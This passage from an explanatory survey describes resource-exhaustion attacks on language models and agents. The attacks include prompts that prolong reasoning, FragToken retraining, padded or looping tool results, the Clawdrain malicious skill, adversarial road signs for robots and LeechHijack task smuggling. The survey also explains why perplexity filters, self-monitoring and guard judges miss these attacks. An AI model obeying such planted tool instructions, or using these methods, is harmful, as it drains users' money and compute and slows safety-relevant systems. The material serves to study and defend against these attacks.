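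| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,889 | 8,043 | 12,147 | 4.2 |

The paper's headline factor of 26.1 compares DeepSeek-R1's longest replies with and without the attack. It depends heavily on a low baseline, since Qwen3-Thinking used ten times as many tokens on the original problems and gave longer replies under attack. The averages in the fourth column also make the attack look stronger, because they come from the last round of a search that kept whatever had produced long, hesitant replies. Leaving out a premise by hand already accounted for 38% to 63% of the increase. People can write unanswerable questions without an algorithm, and they do so by accident.

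An attacker can also run the search on a smaller open model instead of an expensive one. Problems evolved on Qwen3-14B multiplied average token use on the four larger models by 2.3 to 8.1 on a set of simple word problems.

It is hard to say whether the model still answers correctly under this attack, because many of the altered problems have no right answer. The best reply to such a problem would be a short note that the question doesn't follow from the facts. The model's reasoning would contain repeated corrections and contradictions, but its final reply alone might look like a reasonable response to a confused question.

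### Spelling the same text with more tokens

All the attacks so far make the model write more text, even if some of that text is hidden. FragToken, published in September 2026, makes it write the same text in smaller pieces. A tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, gives each text one standard sequence of tokens, but other sequences can produce the same text. A common word is usually one token, but the model could also write it as several fragments, or even letter by letter. Models rarely do this because they learn from the standard sequences.

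Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained models to prefer spellings that use more tokens for the same text. In one of their examples, a seven-word sentence takes 8 tokens in the standard spelling, and the altered model used 19. The sentence looks the same on the screen, but each extra token needs another pass through the network.

Breaking every word into the smallest possible pieces multiplied the number of tokens by 4.11, but it also reduced average accuracy on three tests from 81.9% to 72.4%. That drop might alert the victim, so the researchers chose a milder version. For each training example they calculated *R*, the number of tokens in the most broken-up spelling divided by the number in the standard one. They then aimed for an expansion of

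ρ = 1 + (1 − β)(*R* − 1)

with β set to 0.5 and ρ kept between 2 and 5. *R* averaged 4.55, which gives a ρ of about 2.8. They rejoined fragments according to the tokenizer's own rules, so that the pieces would be familiar to the model. The training answers came from the model itself, which meant that it had to learn new spellings but little new content.

On the same three tests, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters used 1.99 to 2.46 times as many tokens as the standard spelling of their answers would need. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points for three models and rose for the fourth. The loss was larger in maths, where Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 78.5%. On 50 everyday requests, an altered model used 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long as the original, although its visible replies were 10% shorter.

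Reading the text would not reveal this cost. Judged by the text's length, the cost would seem lower, and the researchers' check for repeated phrases flagged 4% of the replies, the same as for the unaltered model. Anyone with the tokenizer can detect the extra tokens by tokenizing the visible text in the standard way and comparing that count with the number of tokens the model generated. Customers can't do this for reasoning they never see.

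The attack's effect is limited, much like that of attacks on zero-skipping, because a text contains only so many pieces. The attack also requires far more control than a malicious prompt, because the attacker has to change the model's weights before the victim starts using the model. The researchers imagine a contractor who adapts an open model for a company. After that, every request from every user costs more, without further action by the attacker. By contrast, when only 10% of requests were malicious, none of the seven other attacks the researchers tested raised total token use by more than 50%.

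The contractor in this scenario has no obvious way to profit, but a company that sells access by the token could train its own model this way and bill for 19 tokens instead of 8. There is no documented case of this, or of the deliberately wordy provider in the survey.

### What the attacker has to control

| Attack | Where the excess appears | Does the answer survive? | What the attacker must control |
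|---|---|---|---|
| Engorgio | Reply | Usually no real question | The prompt, plus a copy of the model's weights |
| Crabs | Reply | Not reported in the later comparison | The prompt |
| Chatter Attack | Reasoning | Often not | Text placed before the question |
| OverThink | Reasoning, often hidden | Mostly, on easy questions | A document the model reads |
| ThinkTrap | Reply or reasoning | No real question | The prompt |
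| Genetic algorithm | Reasoning | Often no right answer exists | The prompt |
| FragToken | Number of tokens per word | Mostly | The model's training |

An attacker who controls only the prompt is normally the customer, so under metered billing the attacker pays for the extra tokens. The attack makes sense against a free service, a flat subscription or another company's chatbot, or as a way to slow down other users. OverThink and FragToken can cost people money even if they have sent nothing unusual. The Chatter Attack could too, if a dishonest intermediary added the prefix to its customers' requests.

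Many of these results come from models that better ones have since replaced. Engorgio's original targets are the oldest, and later tests suggest that its effect has shrunk. The genetic algorithm's targets date from 2025, and FragToken has results only for small open models. The Chatter Attack's test on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the best evidence that a large model from 2026 is still vulnerable to a search that uses only queries. None of these experiments used GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

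### When the delay is dangerous

Extra tokens take time, and for a machine that acts in the physical world, the delay may matter more than the added cost. Han and colleagues studied robots that decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. These models can read signs, so an attacker can give the model text to reason about by putting a sign in front of the camera, without touching the robot or its software.

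The researchers first collected sentences that tended to prolong reasoning, such as calculations, moral dilemmas and complicated instructions about format. A genetic algorithm then combined parts of these sentences into longer signs. Generating a full reply to every candidate would have been slow, because successful signs produce long replies. The algorithm therefore scored most candidates by checking the first 32 tokens of the model's reply for words that had often appeared at the start of long replies. This score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full response time.

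The researchers added the four best signs to 3,000 road photographs and tested three models. Average response times rose by a factor of up to 6.96 on Gemma3, the model on which they had developed the signs. On Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, response times rose by factors of 1.15 to 3.11, depending on the sign and the model. Signs with random text had almost no effect, so the delay did not come simply from having more words to read.

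Attack prompts written for chatbots also worked poorly when used as signs. ThinkTrap's prompts left response times within 6% of normal on all three models. OverThink's raised response times by at most 12% on Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, but multiplied Gemma3's by 2.4 to 3.8.

In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to respond to a scene containing random text and 47.7 seconds when the text was one of the attack signs. The sign described a hypothetical emergency, and the model alternated between considering that emergency and what the photograph showed. A test that judged only the action the model eventually chose could have passed it, but a delivery robot that kept moving at walking pace, about 1.4 metres per second, would have travelled another 55 metres in the extra time.

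The effect also occurred with a physical sign, not only with edited photographs. The researchers printed the sign on A3 paper and stood it about two metres from the camera of a small robotic vehicle in an office. Response times rose by a factor of 4.74 on Kimi-VL, 2.06 on Qwen3-VL and 2.03 on Gemma3.

The vehicle stayed still, and no experiment measured a collision or a missed stop. A model that takes eight seconds to respond even without an attack is too slow for emergency braking, so a sensible designer would leave that to a faster system. The risk is greater for slower decisions, such as whether to enter a junction or how to get around an obstacle, and it depends on what the robot does while it waits. If it stops, it would lose time and perhaps block the way. If it carries on with its last instruction, it could hit something.

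## Why does an agent pay for the same text many times?

An agent's host usually resends the whole session history with every call to the model, so the customer pays for an early tool result again at each later call. Hosts do this because a model retains nothing between calls. OpenAI tells developers that each request is independent, so the prompt has to contain all the information the model needs. OpenAI can store the conversation on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the customer still pays for all the earlier input tokens at every call.

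### Adding up the input

Suppose that a session starts with a prompt of *P* tokens and that each tool result adds *T* tokens. The first call has *P* input tokens, the second has *P* + *T*, and the *i*-th has *P* + (*i* − 1)*T*. Over *N* calls, the total is

*N* × *P* + [*N*(*N* − 1)/2] × *T*

because 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1) equals *N*(*N* − 1)/2. The model's own messages also stay in the history, and a larger *T* can account for them.

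An agent that starts with a 2,000-token prompt and adds a 1,000-token result after each call sends 230,000 input tokens over 20 calls. The tools returned only 19,000 tokens of that text, but the customer pays for each result ten times on average, from 19 times for the first to once for the last. A host that kept no results would send only 40,000 tokens, but the agent could then make little use of what it had looked up. Doubling the calls to 40 raises the total to 860,000 tokens, almost four times as many.

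*Green SARC* (2026) points out that this quadratic growth comes from resending everything with each call, not from long conversations as such. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares it with a host that keeps every prompt at a fixed size *W*. That host's total input over *N* calls is *N* × *W*, so doubling the calls only doubles the input. Ordinary hosts also limit prompt size by summarizing older parts of the history, but only once the history nears the model's input limit, when each call is already very long.

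The same build-up occurs in real use. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of nearly a billion tokens, 94.8% were earlier text the model was rereading, and 0.4% were output. Over a session, the average amount of old text in each call grew from 70,000 tokens to 372,000, while the output per call hardly changed.

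Most of that growth happened from one task to the next. Within a single task, the old text grew by a factor of only 1.4, but each new task began with the history of the earlier ones. A small request late in a long session can therefore use many tokens. When the engineer asked for an explanation, the agent usually called no tools, yet these requests used a median of 182,000 tokens.

### What caching changes

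Providers reduce the price of repeated text through prompt caching. They save the intermediate results in the key-value cache after one call and load them for the next, so the model only has to process the new text.

Saving text costs a little more than processing it normally, and loading it costs much less. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write text to the cache for 30 minutes. Reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal price on most recent models and 0.05 times on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* also lists 1.25 times for writing, with a lifetime of five minutes, and 0.025 times for reading on Claude Fable 5.2. With *w* and *r* for these two multipliers, the input for a session costs as much as

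*w* × [*P* + (*N* − 1)*T*] + *r* × [(*N* − 1)*P* + (*N* − 1)(*N* − 2)*T*/2]

tokens at the normal price. The first part covers new text, which the customer pays to write once. The second covers old text, which the customer pays to read at every later call, and it still contains *N* squared. The table applies the formula to the same example at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, leaving out the cost of output.

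| Calls | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 230,000 | $1.84 | $0.29 |
| 40 | 860,000 | $6.88 | $0.74 |
| 80 | 3,320,000 | $26.56 | $2.11 |
| 160 | 13,040,000 | $104.32 | $6.76 |

Caching saves a lot of money, and it makes the quadratic growth hard to see at first. Doubling the number of calls from 20 to 40 multiplies the cached cost by only 2.5, because most of the money still goes on writing new text. Doubling it from 80 to 160 multiplies the cost by 3.2. Reading starts to cost more than writing after about 2*w*/*r* calls, which is 50 calls at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices and 100 at Claude Fable 5.2's. A lower cache price raises that number, but the cost still eventually grows quadratically.

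In a test of 500 agent sessions with three providers, *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% from caching. Repeated text can still be the largest item on the bill. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong et al., 2026) cites 8,058 real coding sessions in which 95.6% of input tokens came from the cache. Those tokens made up about 59% of the bills, compared with 30% for other input and 11% for output. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) found the same pattern when Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on 500 programming problems. Cache reads were the largest cost at every stage of the work, although Anthropic charges 50 times as much for an output token as for a token read from the cache.

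Reading cached text also takes energy, because the model uses the stored results for all the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated that this took 3.7 watt-hours for a typical call, and that processing the old text from scratch would have taken another 9.3. Their estimate for the whole ten weeks was about 250 kilowatt-hours, whereas a common estimator that ignores input gives about 10. Nobody has checked either method against a meter for prompts this long, so the gap mainly shows how uncertain such estimates are. The researchers also calculated that starting each task in a new session would have reduced their estimate by about 60%.

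### When the cache fails

A cache covers only the text from the start of the prompt to the first change. If one early word differs, the model must process everything after it again at full price. A host can therefore raise the bill by shortening the history.

Suppose that a host deletes *B* tokens from the middle of a prompt, that *S* tokens follow them, and that cached text costs a fraction *c* of the normal price. The deletion saves *c* × *B* on each of the *R* calls that remain, but the host has to pay the full price once for the *S* tokens. It saves money only if

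*R* × *c* × *B* > (1 − *c*) × *S*

In an example from Yang and colleagues, a host deletes 1,000 tokens that come before 5,000 others, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. The deletion saves money only if the session lasts more than another 45 calls.

In another test, keeping only the ten latest tool results reduced the cost of coding agents by 19% for one model and 25% for another when there was no cache discount. When cached text was a tenth of the normal price, it raised the cost by 116% and 87%, because every call from the eleventh result onward changed an early part of the prompt.

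A delay between calls can cause the same problem. On Claude Fable 5.2, reading a 200,000-token history from the cache costs 4 cents, and writing it to the cache again costs $2. If a tool takes six minutes to respond, the five-minute cache may have expired, and the next call then costs 50 times as much for the same text. Customers can pay more for a one-hour cache to avoid this.

*Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how a fault in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from applications to model providers, broke caching for paying customers. From 4 July 2026, a new version moved certain instructions from the middle of the conversation to the top of the prompt. Claude Code added such an instruction about every three turns, and each one invalidated the cache for the whole conversation. For customers who reported the problem, the share of input that came from the cache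 fell from about 90% to 25–45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled.

Every reply was still correct. The company's automated tests missed the fault because they had not measured cache use, and a customer's report identified it on 8 July. The company released a corrected version two days later. Anthropic has described a similar fault in Claude Code itself, which kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning from the history. Anthropic believes the resulting cache failures explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

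### Attacking through tool results

Someone who controls a tool can use the resent history to run up a bill. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker can add to the bill by controlling what an already approved tool returns, but not the user's request, the host's settings or the budget. The tool's name and description stay the same, so a check on which tools the agent may use would not detect the attack.

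A small experiment isolated the mechanism. An agent using a model listed as GPT-5.5 had to find a fact in a three-page document, and the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the tool's results. When they padded only the first result, the next three calls each had about 400 extra input tokens, even though the later results had no padding. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent found the right answer in all eight sessions. Removing the padding before the next call, one of several host-side remedies in the paper, eliminated the excess.

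For their main test, the researchers built a harness called DoW-Bench and used it for 243 runs on six model families, including ordinary runs for comparison. The attacks combine text that costs money with a reason to call the tool again, such as a suggestion that more results are on the next page. In five of the six attack types, the attacker changes only the tool results, while the cross-tool attack also changes the tools' descriptions.

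The table gives the cost per session for the runs that had a listed price, from a slightly larger set of 256.

| Type | What the tool returns | Priced sessions | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Padding of a constant size | 16 | $1.29 | $3.40 |
| Polymorphic | Padding that changes in format and length | 14 | $1.07 | $2.99 |
| Cross-tool | Referrals from one tool to another | 3 | $0.36 | $1.07 |
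| Stealth | Small results at first, large ones later | 19 | $0.58 | $0.72 |
| Weaponized output | Requests for long written analyses | 3 | $0.06 | $0.81 |
| Scheduled | Results that grow at each round | 14 | $0.08 | $1.37 |
| No attack | Ordinary results | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |

The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive ordinary session. Of the 69 priced attacks, 51 cost more than ten cents. These sums are small, but a company's agent may run thousands of sessions a day. The figures are list prices without cache discounts, so a real bill could be lower. The study used fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, and did not estimate how often an attacker could take over a tool.

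### Why one test gives 14,293 and another 1.31

The study's most striking figure is an amplification factor of 14,293, from a direct attack on Mistral Large. It is the input for the whole session divided by the input for the first call. In terms of the earlier formula, that is

*N* + [*N*(*N* − 1)/2] × *T*/*P*

An ordinary session can also score well above 1 on this measure, because it too makes more than one call. The harmless example with 20 calls has a factor of 115. If its starting prompt were 100 tokens instead of 2,000, the factor would be 1,920, even though the session would use fewer tokens. In the study, the median for ordinary runs was between 1 and 55, depending on the model, and one ordinary run reached 209. The figure of 14,293 therefore does not mean that the attack cost 14,293 times as much as normal use.

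Zhang and colleagues also ran a much stricter comparison, in which every session, attacked or ordinary, had four turns and four tool calls. They compared whole sessions and counted cached text at its reduced price. All the sessions completed the task.

| Attack | Cost on Groq, relative to ordinary sessions | Cost on Mistral, relative to ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Stealth | 0.88 | 1.00 |
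| Scheduled | 1.19 | 1.24 |

The attacks raised the cost by at most 31%, and on Groq the stealth attack cost less than no attack. That attack begins with small results, so four turns were probably too few for it to grow.

The formula explains most of the gap between the two tests. With *P* = 2,000 and *T* = 1,000, four calls use 14,000 input tokens. An attacker who doubles the length of every result raises this to 20,000, or 43% more. That is 10 times the input of the first call, but an ordinary session already uses 7 times as much. If the attacker can also keep the agent going for 20 calls, the total becomes 420,000 tokens, 30 times the ordinary session. Most of the damage comes from prolonging the run, which the four-turn test didn't allow.

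The strict test is the better guide to what padding alone does in a short task. The dollar figures are more useful for understanding an agent that nobody stops, though that comparison is less tightly controlled because the ordinary and attacked sessions had different tasks.

### The number of turns a run survives

The padding builds up only if the agent keeps calling the tool, and some models stopped early. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine direct attacks ended within two turns, with an average factor of 23. On the same model, the scheduled attack averaged 117 and the stealth attack, which looks harmless at first, averaged 386. Less aggressive tool results did more damage here because the agent kept calling the tool for longer.

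Zhang and colleagues compared the averages for 24 combinations of model family and attack type, and found that the factor correlated with the number of turns (0.79) and the number of tool calls (0.81). Part of this is arithmetic, because the factor is a sum over calls and each further call increases it. In a more informative analysis, the researchers took 44 recorded attacks and cut each one off after two, three or four turns. The factor was about 4 times as high in the more vulnerable model families as in the others in the full recordings, but only 1.5 times as high in the shortened ones. Much of the apparent difference between models therefore came from how long they kept going.

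It is hard to predict when a run will stop. In 11 runs of the polymorphic attack on Llama-3.3-70B, the median factor was 1, so most runs ended after a single call, but the highest factor was 2,437. A developer who tried the attack two or three times could easily conclude that the model was safe.

An attacker may also be able to set the length of the run. *CARI* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents in which a malicious source presents a long series of failures as expected and tells the agent to continue until it reaches a certain number of attempts. The host had no limit on steps. Ordinary runs used about 6,000 tokens on average, while successful attacks that called for 100 attempts averaged 12 million, about 2,000 times as many. The attack average excludes runs in which the model refused, and the ratio depends on the number of attempts the researchers chose.

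## How can a tool inflate the bill and still return the right answer?

A tool can withhold its result until the agent has done a lot of unnecessary work, then return the same result a legitimate tool would have. The padding in the previous section made the model read more. In the attack that Zhou and colleagues described in January 2026, the model also has to write much more, and output tokens cost more than input tokens.

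### Withholding the result

An agent calls a tool by writing a request with the tool's name and input values, such as a city for a weather forecast. The model generates this request, so the customer pays for it at the output rate. The malicious server prompts the agent to add to each request a step number and a long list of numbers unrelated to the task.

If the list is complete but more steps remain, the server reports progress and requests the next step. If the model has shortened the list, the server requests the same step again. After the last step, the server returns the ordinary result, and the agent answers the user.

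This gets around the usual limit on the length of a reply. If a model can write at most *M* tokens at a time, an attack confined to one reply can't cost more than *M* output tokens. A tool that demands *n* long requests raises the ceiling to

*n* × *M*

In the experiments, *M* was 16,384 and the attack was limited to six tool calls, so the agents could use at most about 98,000 tokens. Under attack they averaged between 57,255 and 90,298, or about 58% to 92% of that maximum.

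As with the padding, the attacker controls only the tool and leaves its name, function and final result unchanged. The attack begins only after the agent has chosen the tool for a legitimate reason.

### Searching for wording that works

Models differ in how readily they go along with such demands, so the wording matters. Zhou and colleagues treat the choice of wording as an optimization problem:

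maximize E[*C*(θ)] subject to P(success) ≥ *p*

Here θ is the server's text, *C* is the number of output tokens in the whole session, and *p* is the lowest success rate the attacker will accept. The second condition helps hide the attack, because a user whose task has failed is likely to investigate.

They solve the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each branch of the tree makes one small edit to the server's text, chosen from 16 kinds. The search tries the edited version on a few requests and scores each attempt by

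*r* = α*m* + β*m*ℓ

where *m* is 1 if the agent went through enough steps in the right order, ℓ is 1 if it also wrote lists of the full length, and both are otherwise 0. The weights α and β are positive, and β is at least as large as α. Length earns nothing unless *m* is 1, so the search first finds wording that keeps the agent coming back and then wording that makes it write more. It goes on to edit the versions that scored well and those it has rarely tried. None of this requires the model's weights.

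The researchers also tested a version they wrote by hand, without any search. On one set of requests, the search raised the average for the model Qwen-3-32B from 37,425 tokens to 65,273, and the attack's success rate from 51.3% to 80.5%. With Llama-3.3-70B, the handwritten version already used 71,032 tokens and succeeded 88.5% of the time. Withholding the result accounts for most of the extra tokens, and the search mainly makes the attack work on models where it would otherwise fail.

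*OTora*, an agent-testing framework presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, is also designed to raise costs by increasing an agent's reasoning or tool use while the agent still completes its task correctly. It searches for text that makes the agent call a tool of the attacker's choice.

### What the simulated attack cost

Zhou and colleagues took 261 requests from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two collections of tasks for testing tool use. They ran six models in a modified version of Qwen-Agent, an open-source agent program, and replaced the tools' real results with fixed placeholder values. The table shows the ToolBench results, with average output tokens per request.

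| Model | Normal tokens | Tokens under attack | Factor | Normal success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100 | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483 | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333 | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 90.4% | 84.3% |

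The highest factor, 658, came from Mistral Large on BFCL.

The claim that the agent still gets the right answer is best supported for Llama. For the other models, the attack's success rate was 6 to 14 percentage points below the normal success rate, and on BFCL the largest gap was 19 points. An attack counts as successful only if the session was long and the answer was right, so the gap includes both wrong answers and sessions that the attack failed to prolong. The placeholders also made the right answer easier to reach, because the agent only had to pass on a fixed value once the tool released it.

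For comparison, OverThink, an attack that gives a model decoy problems to reason about, never averaged more than 13,053 tokens in these tests. A version that repeated the decoy over six tool calls reached at most 15,426, so extra calls alone don't explain the attack's token use. The tool also has to make the model write at length in each call.

Energy use rose with the token counts. The requests for Llama on ToolBench used 5.6 watt-hours with benign tools and 3,159 under attack, 561 times as much. A separate, harmless workload on the same machine lost 35% to 66% of its speed. But the machine was handling up to 25 attacked requests at a time, and a provider with a few such requests among thousands of ordinary ones would see a much smaller effect.

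### Four defences

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether existing defences would catch the attack, starting with a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish scores higher than plain English. The filter scored the user's request and the tool's first response, and raised an alarm only if the higher of the two scores exceeded the highest score for any legitimate tool's description.

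The attack scored between 11.4 and 15.1, well below the alarm levels of 38.6, 59.3 and 93.7 for the three models used as detectors. Its messages are ordinary English, so such a filter has little to detect. The alarm levels were also very lenient and would have let through the OverThink decoys, which scored 15.0 to 18.8. A stricter level would catch more, but it would also flag some legitimate tools.

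The second defence, self-monitoring, prompted the model to consider whether its own behaviour was suspicious enough to abort. The third used two safety judges, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They read the whole session, including every tool call. Self-monitoring and both judges each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked sessions. The researchers attribute this to the model treating the long lists as a required part of the procedure, and to the judges looking for unsafe content when the harm is economic.

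The same three detectors often flagged the OverThink decoys, even though the decoys contain no forbidden request either. In this comparison the decoys were in the user's own request, where they may have looked more out of place than they would in a retrieved document.

The fourth defence was a cap on the tokens or tool calls in each session. Caps limited the worst-case cost, but even under tight limits the attack succeeded at a high rate on most models by using as much of the allowance as it could. None of the four defences compared a session's cost with the tool's usual cost. In the simulator, that comparison would have made the attack easy to detect.

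### A malicious add-on in a real agent

The simulated agent could do little except call the tool. Real agents can usually run programs too, which makes a large difference. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a similar attack for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, handle files and search the web. Users extend it with skills, add-ons made up largely of written instructions, and can install other people's skills from a public registry with a single command.

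The malicious skill in this study offers an ordinary service, such as fetching news headlines. According to its instructions, the data provider first requires a verification procedure. The agent must submit a complete list of numbers at each of several stages, and a small program supplied with the skill rejects any list that is shortened or out of order. Many real services require several steps to log in, so the agent has no obvious reason to refuse.

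The revised version of the paper reports tests on three commercial models in real OpenClaw installations with real billing. The mildest setting required 50 numbers at each of two stages, the middle setting 1,000 at each of three, and the strongest 2,000 at each of five. The table gives the median total input tokens per session and the cost at list prices.

| Model | Normal input | Mildest | Middle | Strongest | Normal cost | Cost at strongest |
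|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 (4.3×) | 91,556 (6.9×) | 218,697 (16.4×) | $0.019 | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 149,523 (2.8×) | 147,991 (2.7×) | 154,844 (2.9×) | $0.008 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 256,792 (4.2×) | 229,354 (3.8×) | 310,394 (5.1×) | $0.187 | $1.011 |

These costs are upper bounds because they leave out cache discounts. At the strongest setting, more than 90% of each model's input came from the cache. The normal figures come from typical requests without the attack, so the factors compare an attacked session with everyday use and don't show how much the attack adds to the cost of a given task.

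### Why the factor fell from 658 to 16

The main reason is that the agents wrote scripts. An agent that followed the strongest version of the skill exactly would write 10,000 numbers, which takes more than 10,000 output tokens. Gemini produced 1,273 output tokens in the whole session. It wrote out parts of the lists itself at first, then switched to a short program that printed them. DeepSeek used a script from early on, and its token use hardly changed as the lists grew from 50 numbers to 2,000. Most of the remaining cost came from the extra calls, because each one sent the agent's instructions and history again.

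The baselines were also much larger than the 87 tokens behind the factor of 658. OpenClaw sends its standing instructions, its tool descriptions and the details of every enabled skill with each call, so even a simple request takes tens of thousands of input tokens. With baselines this large, even Claude's factor of 5.1 represents about 250,000 additional tokens, more than the 205,000 that Gemini's factor of 16.4 represents.

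The simulator's factors are for output tokens, while Clawdrain's 16.4 is for input. The gap is still very large when both studies are compared on output. Clawdrain raised output by a factor of only 2.1 to 15.6, and normal output was a few hundred tokens in both studies. The scripts probably explain most of the gap.

Dong, Lu and colleagues tried to make scripts less useful by changing one value in the list at every stage, so that an agent couldn't resubmit an old list. DeepSeek read the new value and updated its script. In one of these sessions, it still used 3.1 times as many tokens as in a matching ordinary session because it had to make more calls.

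An agent that can program can easily produce predictable text with code, but it has no such shortcut for text that takes real writing, such as a long analysis. Zhou and colleagues note that other kinds of long text could replace the list of numbers. The low factors in OpenClaw may therefore not hold for every attack of this type.

### The costly failure

The most expensive session in the Clawdrain study never returned the expected result. At the strongest setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, after a long period of trial and error. OpenClaw then compressed the history to make room, and the session continued. It used 310,394 input tokens and 5,333 output tokens, at a list price of about $1.01.

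Dong, Lu and colleagues call this a costly failure. Zhou and colleagues would count it as a failed attack because their success rate requires a correct answer, but the victim paid more for it than for any other result in the table. A study that reports only successful attacks can therefore miss the largest losses.

Whether a user would notice an attack depends on the interface. A chat window may show every repeated tool call. A terminal that displays only short progress messages may hide the calls, and the malicious skill specifies those messages. A scheduled task shows nothing while it runs, although the calls still appear in logs and usage records. In two example sessions that returned the right result, the attack added 24 seconds on DeepSeek and 56 seconds on Gemini, which an attentive user might find odd.

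### Tools that send the agent in circles

The attacks above use one tool that withholds its result. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) show in *Overthinking Loops in Agents* that a group of simple tools can keep an agent busy by referring it from one to the next. They wrote 14 such tools. Some ask the agent to repeat text, some send it through rounds of checking and refinement, and others add side tasks such as listing edge cases. Each request seems reasonable, but the last tool in a chain sends the agent back to the first.

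The user's task doesn't need any of these tools. The attacker only has to get them onto the agent's list of available tools, for example by publishing them in an open registry. Lee and colleagues report that trojanized MCP packages have already appeared on npm, a public software registry.

Their most realistic test used Qwen-Code, a coding agent, with 44 ordinary tools. They chose seven programming problems that every model could solve in a standard installation, then added the 14 looping tools. The token counts in the table include both input and output.

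| Model | Normal tokens | Tokens with looping tools | Token factor | Time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 | 10.4 |

The damage varied widely around the averages. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens, 971 times the normal amount. Some sessions ran until they exhausted their budgets and produced no output. The budgets allowed up to 1,000 turns per session and 20 consecutive tool calls per turn, so a host with stricter limits would have stopped these sessions sooner.

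The looping tools often led to wrong answers. In a second, general-purpose agent, they multiplied token use by up to 14.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, most models stayed close to their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, three of the six models fell below 10% accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that programming and maths involve more intermediate checks, and that each check is another point where the tools can divert the agent. The agent may run out of budget or spoil a correct solution when forced to refine it.

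The attack was stronger when GLM-4.7 also had ordinary tools. On HumanEval, the model used 7.6 times its normal number of tokens with only the looping tools, and 14.6 times with 100 ordinary ones added. The researchers guess that ordinary calls break up the repetition and make the loop harder to recognize.

The researchers also tried NoWait, which shortens reasoning by preventing a model from writing words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Token use still rose by a factor of up to 15.4, because NoWait shortens individual steps while these tools add steps. They tested only models with openly available weights because they were concerned that attacking commercial services would violate the services' terms of use.

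### Filling the machine's memory and disk

An agent can also use up the resources of the computer it runs on. Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for this problem in 20 popular open-source agents in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, presented at a security conference in 2026. They found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the agents, and 15 of the flaws have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The attacker in their study is an ordinary user who sends requests through the agent's web page.

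The attacker's method depends on how long the agent keeps its data. Some data lasts for a single exchange, so the attacker has to exhaust the machine with one request, for instance by making the agent load the same huge file repeatedly. Other data builds up over a conversation and disappears when it ends. The agent keeps a third kind permanently.

One agent in the study downloads files on request and never deletes them. Its developers limited each download to 30 seconds, or about 300 megabytes, and capped the number of turns in a conversation. But a user can open a new conversation and download another file, and about 33 such downloads would fill 10 gigabytes of free disk space. Each request is harmless on its own, and the agent correctly reports each time that the download succeeded.

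The testing program AgentDoS first analyses an agent's source code to find operations that store data and how long the agent keeps that data. A language model then writes requests that should trigger those operations, and revises them to use more memory or disk until the agent stops responding. Testing one agent took about six hours and $44 of model use on average.

Luo and colleagues gave each agent only the minimum hardware it required, or 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 of disk if its developers named no minimum. A larger server would take longer to fill. The flaws mainly stop the agent from working for everyone, rather than inflating a token bill as Clawdrain does. Computer-use agents can also tie up a machine by starting background processes with no clear condition for ending them, as Zhang and colleagues mention in their survey.

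### Putting the agent to work for someone else

Unlike these attacks, which harm the victim without giving the attacker anything of direct value, LeechHijack makes someone else's agent do the attacker's computing jobs. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that correctly does its advertised job, such as formatting data. When certain conditions are met, the tool also contacts the attacker's server, collects a task and includes it in the data it returns. The agent treats the task as part of its own work, solves it and also completes the user's request.

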